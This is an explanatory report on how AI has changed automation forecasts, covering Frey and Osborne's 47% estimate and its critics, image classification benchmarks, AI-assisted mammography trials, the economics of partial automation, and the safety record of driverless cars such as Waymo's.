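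Polanyi's paradox rests on a weak premise, that a person must write the rules. To get a computer to read handwritten digits, a programmer can instead collect thousands of images labelled with the correct digit and write a program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers to turn an image into a guess. The first guesses are useless, but after each one the program compares its guess with the label and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, it can read digits that were not in the collection, although nobody has written a rule for what makes a 7 a 7.

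The computer still follows explicit instructions, but they describe how to learn from examples rather than how to read. The programmer no longer has to understand the skill, but the method needs plenty of examples and a way to mark the answers. Frey and Osborne cite translation, where Google could measure its program against the work of United Nations staff, who translate official documents into six languages. Left turns can also be recorded, though they are harder to mark than digits or sentences.

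Autor and colleagues had seen that this might happen. They wrote that non-routine cognitive tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and they mentioned in a footnote neural networks, the kind of learning program just described. They left neural networks out of the theory because these had played little part in the computer revolution until then. The best speech recognition of the time could handle words and short phrases, but only very simple conversation.

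Some ways round the paradox did not need machine learning. A cash machine replaces much of a bank teller's work without checking a signature or making small talk. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings until the task becomes routine. Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, made warehouse robots that navigated by reading bar-code stickers on the floor, a much easier task than recognising a warehouse.

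### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

By 2013, the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne thought the routine rule no longer described what computers could do. They argued that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, unless it involved one of three "bottlenecks". The first was perception and manipulation, such as finding and handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room. The others were creative intelligence and social intelligence, which includes negotiating, persuading and caring for people. They then estimated how many American jobs the bottlenecks protected.

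First, a group of machine-learning researchers read the job descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each occupation 1 or 0. A 1 meant that, given enough data, the latest computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

Next, Frey and Osborne described every occupation by nine features from the O\*NET database. Three related to perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two represented creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four represented social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). O\*NET rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly into crates is medium, and performing open-heart surgery is high.

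They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels from features, on the 70 labelled occupations. It gives each occupation a score *f* and converts the score into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Occupations with similar features get similar scores. The relationship between features and scores need not be a straight line, so originality could matter a lot in one kind of job and hardly at all in another.

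To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This means they had labelled jobs consistently, but nobody could have checked in 2013 whether they were right about which jobs machines could do.

Finally, Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on all 702 occupations. They called a probability of automation above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. They found that 47% of US employment was at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

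| Occupation | Researchers' own label | Classifier's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | None | 0.98 |
| Accountants and auditors | Automatable | 0.94 |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | Automatable | 0.89 |
| Construction labourers | None | 0.88 |
| Heavy truck drivers | None | 0.79 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | Automatable | 0.69 |
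| Computer programmers | None | 0.48 |

The researchers had been confident that machines could not replace waiters, but the classifier rated the job as automatable. Although Frey and Osborne counted the classifier's ability to correct mistaken labels as a strength, the original label looks more sensible here. The researchers considered delivery drivers automatable, but the classifier scored the job 0.01 below the high-risk threshold.

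In Frey and Osborne's 2013 study, low-risk occupations scored an average of 51 for originality and 48 for persuasion, while high-risk ones averaged 32 on both. Manual dexterity showed the opposite pattern, averaging 22 for low-risk occupations and 36 for high-risk ones. Jobs that needed skilled hands therefore got little protection from robots' clumsiness, even though it was supposed to be one of the three bottlenecks to automation. Ten years earlier, Autor and colleagues had used finger dexterity as a sign that a job was routine. Frey and Osborne listed it as an obstacle to automation, but the occupations they scored as high risk needed slightly more of it than the low-risk ones.

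Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, although many people took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. They did expect the high-risk occupations to become automatable "perhaps over the next decade or two". They described a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, followed by a slower period while engineers worked on the bottlenecks.

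### From 47% to 9%

In the best-known reply, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn put the figure for the United States at 9% by allowing for differences between people with the same job title.

A hypothetical group of 100 bookkeeping clerks shows how much this can matter. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a single probability of 0.98, so all 100 clerks count as high risk. But suppose 80 of them also chase late payers, train new staff and explain the accounts to the owner, and these tasks lower the probability for their jobs to 0.5. Then only the other 20 are above the 0.7 threshold for high risk, even though the assumptions about what software can do haven't changed.

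The sharp cut-off makes the gap larger. A clerk whose probability of automation drops from 0.98 to 0.65 is no longer counted, although most of the job may still be automatable. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their method ignored differences within occupations, and the critics were right about this. But the lower figure is also biased if it treats the mix of tasks as fixed. An employer with 100 clerks could give all the telephoning to 20 of them and automate the other 80 jobs. Frey and Osborne describe something similar in Japanese construction, where firms move work from muddy building sites into factories so that robots can do it.

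### The rule in hindsight

Large job losses did not follow. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on automation and employment, concluded that the widespread effects people had feared from the AI of the 2010s had not appeared. This counts against the more alarming readings of the 47%, but is weaker evidence about what machines could do. The review notes that most such estimates measure whether automating a task is technically feasible, and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone does it.

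A bigger problem for the older predictions is that different workers now look most exposed. Frey and Osborne found that the risk of automation fell steeply as wages and education rose, and expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers. The estimates that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared, most of them made with language models in mind, instead converge on high-wage jobs as the most exposed. Levy and Murnane had advised preparing people for work that involves problem-solving and communication, much of which now looks exposed.

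Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to build a ranking that would not go out of date with each new technology. It starts from Moravec's paradox. Schaal had language models rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four factors:

- how much people differ in their ability to do the task, which Schaal uses as a sign that the skill evolved late and should be easier for machines
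- how much digital data exists to learn from
- how much tacit knowledge the task takes
- how far the human brain has an efficiency advantage over neural networks, as it does in controlling the body

In Schaal's scores, management, engineering and science are the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, farming and construction are the least. This nearly reverses the 2013 ranking, in which construction labourers scored 0.88 and most managers were at low risk. Schaal's scores have no positive relationship with the indices made before language models.

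The new ranking should also be read with some caution. Schaal presents it as a measure of how automatable tasks fundamentally are, but chose the factors in 2025, when it was already clear that language models were better at writing code than robots were at mending roofs. The scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of exposure to language models, but that index also relied partly on a language model's ratings of the same tasks, so the two may share mistakes. A high score for management does not mean that a machine could run a company, because the index rates tasks one at a time.

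The routine rule worked well as long as programs could only follow instructions that people had spelled out. It explains why software took over the arithmetic of bookkeeping decades before anyone could automate driving. It failed as a forecast once programs could learn skills that nobody could put into words. Frey and Osborne recognised this for perception, but they returned to the old premise for creativity and social skill. They thought the main obstacle to a creative computer was that people could not state their creative values clearly enough to program them, and that a machine would need someone to supply the common sense that people find hard to articulate. Language models have since learned a good deal of both from text, without anyone writing the rules. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review experiments in which AI improved individuals' creative work but made different people's ideas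 more alike.

Tacit knowledge may still protect some workers, though more narrowly than Polanyi's paradox suggested. Schaal finds that tasks that involve more tacit knowledge tend to belong to better-paid jobs, and links this to signs that AI has hurt junior workers more than senior ones. An experienced bookkeeper may know that one customer always pays in the end and another needs a phone call on the first of the month. A program could learn this as easily as it learns to read a 7, but only if somebody had recorded it.

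## 2012 to 2026: classifying photographs and medical images

In 2012 a program from the University of Toronto won a photo-labelling contest by a very large margin. It learned to recognise things such as foxes and mushrooms from 1.2 million photographs that people had already labelled, so nobody had to describe what they look like. This got round Polanyi's paradox, the problem that people know more than they can tell.

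Most specialists had not expected this to work. In a new preface to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that most vision researchers thought a program needed careful design by someone who understood the task in detail. A leading conference had rejected a paper by the neural network researcher Yann LeCun on the grounds that a system that learned everything from examples gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

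### How a network learns to label a photograph

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. The Toronto program shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 dots, with three numbers per dot for red, green and blue. A neural network turns these numbers into a score for each possible label in several stages, called layers, by multiplying them by other numbers, called weights, and adding the results. The Toronto network had eight layers and 60 million weights. Its first layer compared patches of the image 11 dots across with simple patterns, and later layers combined the results. The weights start out random, so the first labels are guesses.

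Suppose there are only three labels, and the network gives a photograph of a fox a score of 1 for "fox", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". The program turns each score *z* into a probability by calculating e^*z* and dividing by the total for all the labels. This gives 24% for fox, 67% for dog and 9% for cat. The penalty for error depends on the probability *p* that the network gave to the correct label:

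penalty = −ln(*p*)

Here the penalty is −ln(0.24), or about 1.4. If the network had given "fox" 90%, the penalty would have been only 0.1.

The program then works out how much the penalty would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. A method called backpropagation does this for every weight by working backwards through the layers. The program changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty:

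new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the penalty rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in a weight, and the step size is 0.01, training lowers that weight by 0.005. One such change makes almost no difference. Training the Toronto network took five or six days of repeated passes through its photographs, on two graphics cards made for video games.

A network with 60 million weights can reduce its penalty by memorising 1.2 million photographs, but that would not help it label new ones. To make memorising harder, Krizhevsky and colleagues cut slightly different squares out of each photograph and added their mirror images. A square could be shifted to 32 positions horizontally and 32 vertically, so each photograph had 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions. They tested the network on a separate set of photographs that it had not trained on.

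The same procedure works for more than foxes. It can learn to find tumours in X-rays, for example, if somebody has collected enough X-rays and labelled them correctly.

### The ImageNet contest

The labelled photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million images from the web that paid online workers had sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used 1,000 of these categories. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and its "top-five error" was the share of photographs for which none of the five was correct.

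The Toronto network's error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its makers used some extra images from outside the contest, but without them the error rate was still only 16.4%, according to the organisers' account of the contest, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014). Learning networks soon replaced other methods. The later results below come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

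| Year | Winning program | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | The Toronto network, later called AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, since there was little left to measure.

The common claim that machines passed human level on ImageNet in 2015 is based on a human error rate of 5.1%, which comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Their first annotator, whose error rate was the 5.1%, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%.

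About 37% of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar kinds of animal (the contest had more than 120 breeds of dog). Another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list, so most of the errors had little to do with eyesight. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8% on the same images. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while the annotator made no errors of that kind. The program also made more errors than the annotator on filtered photos, paintings and plush toys.

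The 5.1% human error rate is a fair measure of how well a motivated person does at an odd task after some practice, not a limit on what people can do. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, compared with an error of 4.9% for GoogLeNet. A dog breeder would presumably have done better on the photographs of dogs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, the first result below the human figure, but warned that this did not mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

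### Unusual viewpoints

Photographs on the web tend to show objects the way people like to photograph them, such as a chair standing upright in a room. In 2019 a test called ObjectNet used pictures of household objects lying on their sides, seen from odd angles or in unexpected rooms. Programs that had done well on ImageNet did much worse on ObjectNet.

Since then, general-purpose models that handle both text and images have largely replaced programs that only choose a label. They are much better at identifying what is in a picture, but many still have trouble with changes in viewpoint. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a scene after the viewpoint had turned by 45 degrees or more. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, was right 90% of the time when the view stayed the same and 19% when it turned, below the 25% expected from guessing. A human observer scored 100% when the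 view stayed the same and 82% when it turned. None of the 14 open models scored above 31% on the turned views, and larger models did no better than small ones.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reported a similar result for single objects. Nine open models could usually tell that an object had turned, averaging 84%. When they had to judge whether it had turned by more or less than 90 degrees, they averaged 37%, compared with 33% for guessing and 93% for people. Commercial models did better overall but had the same weakness.

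Models score lowest on tasks that require looking back at a picture several times. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six leading models solved 9 of 85 such problems (11%), while three people averaged 96%. The models dated from mid-2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The test's designers also chose problems they expected to be hard for machines, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle ordinary photographs.

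### Easy questions, sixteen times

In November 2026, Google researchers published a set of 544 easy questions that is a better guide to the newest models. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, which could not use any tools, on these questions.

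The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers grouped the questions into 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. They estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. On this stricter measure the five best models averaged 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

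Small error rates add up quickly over repeated tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, a single-try score of 97.8% would have given 0.978^16, or about 70%, on the family measure. It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only on some tries. The second kind is harder to manage because a trial run may not reveal it.

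A language model that sorted the wrong answers estimated that 73% were due to errors in visual perception. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Many wrong answers were off by only one. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 on visual ones.

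Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper. They did best on the visual questions and worst on arithmetic, logic and language, the reverse of the models' order. Moravec's contrast between reasoning and perception therefore still holds for easy questions, although the models now score high on both.

These results do not show that people are more reliable than the best models. People answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, less than the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer a family of questions 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. They also kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had got wrong, which makes the test harder for models than everyday use.

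The gap in vision is also closing fast. On the strict measure for the visual families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three creators of the 2012 network, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years.

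The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The website scores public predictions about AI and marks this one as missed. It also cites a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow another 26% between 2023 and 2055, and that the shortage will continue.

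The headcount shows that Hinton's advice was bad, because a country that had followed it would now have an even worse shortage. But the headcount is weaker evidence about whether software can read scans as well as a radiologist, because hospitals can hire more radiologists while the software improves, and reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Researchers have to test the software on scans to find out how well it reads them.

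### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is well suited to AI image classification because the reading is repetitive and the question is narrow. In many countries, two radiologists independently examine every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of German screening, notes that each radiologist may look at hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer.

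The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software first rated each mammogram for risk of cancer. One radiologist read those rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

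*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

The detection rates depend on "interval cancers", which screening missed and doctors found before the next screening round or within two years. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and doctors found another 1.55 later, so screening caught 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Without AI, screening found 5.0 and doctors found another 1.76 later, so screening caught about 74%.

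The trial's main aim was to check that AI did not lead to more interval cancers. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that the top of this range had to be below 20% more, so the AI passed, but the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The reported results do not cover deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure.

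*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists did by 44.2%. Most of the reduction came from dropping the second reader, since about 90% of the mammograms were each read by only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Without AI, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, which makes 200 readings for every 100 women. With AI, 90 of those mammograms are read once and 10 are read twice, which makes 110 readings, or 45% fewer.

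These two reviews report that studies elsewhere also found more cancers with AI. Only the Swedish study in this table assigned women at random. The South Korean study compared readings of the same women's mammograms with and without AI. In the German and Danish studies, other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

| Country | Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
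| Sweden | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Germany | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| South Korea | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Denmark | 8.2 | 7.0 |

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so it tested AI as a replacement for only the second reader. ScreenTrustCAD came closer to testing full replacement. In that study, the software alone led to the detection of about as many cancers as two radiologists did (ratio 0.98, range 0.93 to 1.04). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a mammogram flagged by the software went to a meeting of radiologists, so the software still did not make the final decision.

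This evidence suggests that Hinton was roughly right about one narrow task, though his prediction was some years early. The software is designed to answer a single question about one kind of image, while a radiologist may have to work out from a whole scan why a patient is in pain.

### Why the last points of accuracy cost so much

Even where software could do all of the looking, it may be cheaper to let it do most of the looking and pay a person for the rest. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, worked out when this is so. In their model, a firm that uses AI for a visual task pays

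cost = [*δ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *δ*)] × *W* + *κ*

*W* is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and *δ* is the share of their time they spend looking. *r* is the share of the looking that AI takes over, and *κ* is the cost of building and running a system accurate enough to do that.

Suppose a clinic pays $100,000 a year for a task that is 80% visual. A system that does 90% of the visual work costs $15,000 a year and leaves $28,000 in wages, for a total of $43,000. A system that does all of the visual work costs $60,000 and leaves $20,000 in wages, for a total of $80,000. Automating the last tenth of the visual work would save $8,000 in wages but add $45,000 to the cost of the system, so the clinic should keep a person for it.

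The cost rises this steeply because each improvement takes more data and computing than the one before. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier under 80 combinations of data, size and number of categories, and fitted a curve to its errors. With two categories, the part of the error that depends on the number of training steps *T* is proportional to 1/*T*^0.4. Halving that part takes about 6 times as many steps, and cutting it to a tenth takes more than 300 times as many.

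In one example with two categories, a small system does 80% of the looking that people would otherwise do. A larger one does 91%, but training it takes four times as much data and a hundred times as much computing. The task is harder with more categories. With 500, the small system does 35% of the looking and the larger one does 75%.

This helps explain which jobs the model picks out. Airport baggage screeners sort what they see into few categories. If firms in the same industry shared systems, AI could profitably take over about 24% of a screener's working time, nearly all of it by fully automating particular tasks. For zoologists, who may have to tell 260 species apart, the figure is 6%, and people would still do part of every task.

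Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only when each firm builds its own system, in which case automation makes sense for 11% of the pay that goes to visual work, and most of it is partial. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would be cheapest for 96% of that pay. In the clinic example, 100 clinics sharing the better system would pay $600 each, and none of them would have a reason to keep a person for the last tenth of the visual work.

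Many firms already buy image software instead of building it. Transpara, for example, is a commercial program for reading mammograms that is approved in both the United States and Europe. The cost of accuracy is therefore a good explanation of why a small factory still has a human inspector, but a poor one of why screening programmes still have radiologists. The model also includes only one benefit of AI, the wages it saves. It sets the required accuracy at the error rate that workers reported as typical for their job and assigns no value to fewer errors, so it would leave out the benefit of the extra cancers found in Sweden.

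## 2004 to 2026: driving

Driving software has to act immediately on what it recognises, because a car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second and anyone on the street may do something unexpected. Software that reads a mammogram, by contrast, can leave the decision to a radiologist. Before self-driving cars, no machine had made so many decisions in such an open setting without human approval.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the effort with a series of races. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for the fastest robot vehicle over about 150 miles of the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, got stuck after 7.3 miles. In October 2005, 22 of the 23 finalists beat that distance and five completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Stanley's lasers could measure the ground only a short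 way ahead, but its camera could see further. Its software used the patches the lasers had found to be flat as labelled examples, and learned from them to recognise safe ground in the camera's images.

Neither race had any traffic. In November 2007 DARPA held its next competition on mock city streets at a closed air force base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. Google hired several engineers from these teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo, now the largest American operator of driverless taxis.

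### From sensing to steering

A driverless car repeats the same few steps many times a second, starting with collecting data from its sensors. Cameras pick up colours and signs, radar measures speed, and lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the object is 30 metres away. Waymo's cars use all three sensors, while Tesla's rely on cameras.

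Neural networks then pick out the cars, cyclists, kerbs and traffic lights, having learned from labelled examples much as photo classifiers do. Other networks predict where each road user will go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. People don't have to label the training data for this step, because a recording of a cyclist also shows what the cyclist did next.

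Next the software chooses a path, which requires weighing outcomes as well as predicting them. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and slowing down would delay the passengers by two seconds. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the pedestrian steps out, slowing is right as long as hitting someone is worse than 2,000 seconds of delay, as it clearly is. If the chance is one in a billion, slowing is right only if hitting someone is worse than 2 billion seconds of delay, or about 63 years, and a car that slowed for every risk that small would hardly move. A network can estimate the probability, but engineers determine how bad a collision is relative to a delay, either by setting numerical penalties for each or by choosing which human drivers the software should copy.

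Finally, the software turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration, mostly with control formulas that engineers have used for decades. Recognition and prediction are now almost entirely learned. Path planning began as hand-written rules and searches through possible routes, but companies have been replacing these with networks trained on human driving. Since 2024 Tesla has used a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. This is how software came to make the left turn across traffic that Levy and Murnane thought nobody could reduce to rules.

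A mistake in one step can cause a mistake in the next. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and other object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The employee at the wheel, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone.

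Planning is hard even when recognition is perfect. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulated traffic and gave it the correct position of everything around it. The program still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver.

### The levels of automation

The engineering body SAE International grades driving systems from 0 to 5. The descriptions of the upper four levels below are based on *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund.

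| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions without supervision | Nothing, within those conditions |
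| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4. Nobody has built a Level 5 car. The system Tesla sells to car owners as "Full Self-Driving" is at Level 2 because the owner has to supervise it constantly.

The levels describe who has to do what, but are a poor guide to how well the system drives. A Level 2 system that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles may seem excellent to an owner who goes a month without having to correct it. At that rate, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel would make 4,000 dangerous mistakes a week.

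### Why the promises for 2020 failed

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Nissan promised in 2013 to sell them by 2020, and Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a later date for lorries, expecting machines to drive them as well as people do by about 2027.

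Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, according to *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). Five or six average American drivers together cover about the same distance in a year.

One reason for the delay is that cars often meet odd events, even though each kind is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will then meet an odd event about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles of testing, it will have met fewer than 10% of the kinds, so about nine in ten of the odd events it meets next will be new to it. Software can handle some events it has never met, as people do, but engineers cannot tell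 in advance which ones.

New cases were still turning up in 2026. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Most people know that a line of cones across a ramp means the ramp is closed, even if they have never seen that arrangement.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

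Companies also had to show that their cars were safe, which is difficult because human drivers rarely kill anyone. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe.

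Let *R* be the chance of driving one mile without a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *R*^*n*. To be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than human drivers, a company needs enough deathless miles that cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of the same result:

*R*^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When the death rate per mile, *r*, is tiny, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*r*. So *n* is about 3/*r*, or 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, which is about 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause three deaths over that distance on average.

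A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That assumes no deaths, and a single one would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate close to the human one to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

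Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. They were right about the fleets of the time, since Google had 55 cars. By February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. But most of that evidence came from carrying passengers on public streets, so before then the company had to rely on methods such as simulation. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

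### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Phoenix accounted for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million and Los Angeles for 67 million, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

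| Crashes in which someone was injured | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

The figures count every crash, whoever caused it. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because in most of them another vehicle now hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

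Waymo's staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes two of these papers, both by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The figures for human drivers are less certain than Waymo's own, because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while drivers never report many of theirs to the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises their injury rate to match. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

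The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or exhausted and people driving old cars. Insurance claims allow a partial correction for the age of the cars. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, found that over about 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Nobody has a reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

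The comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have still driven too few miles to compare deaths. Their total of 271.3 million is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes that nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another of them. RAND's human death rate also covers all American roads, including rural ones, where crashes are more often fatal.

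The best independent check is the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

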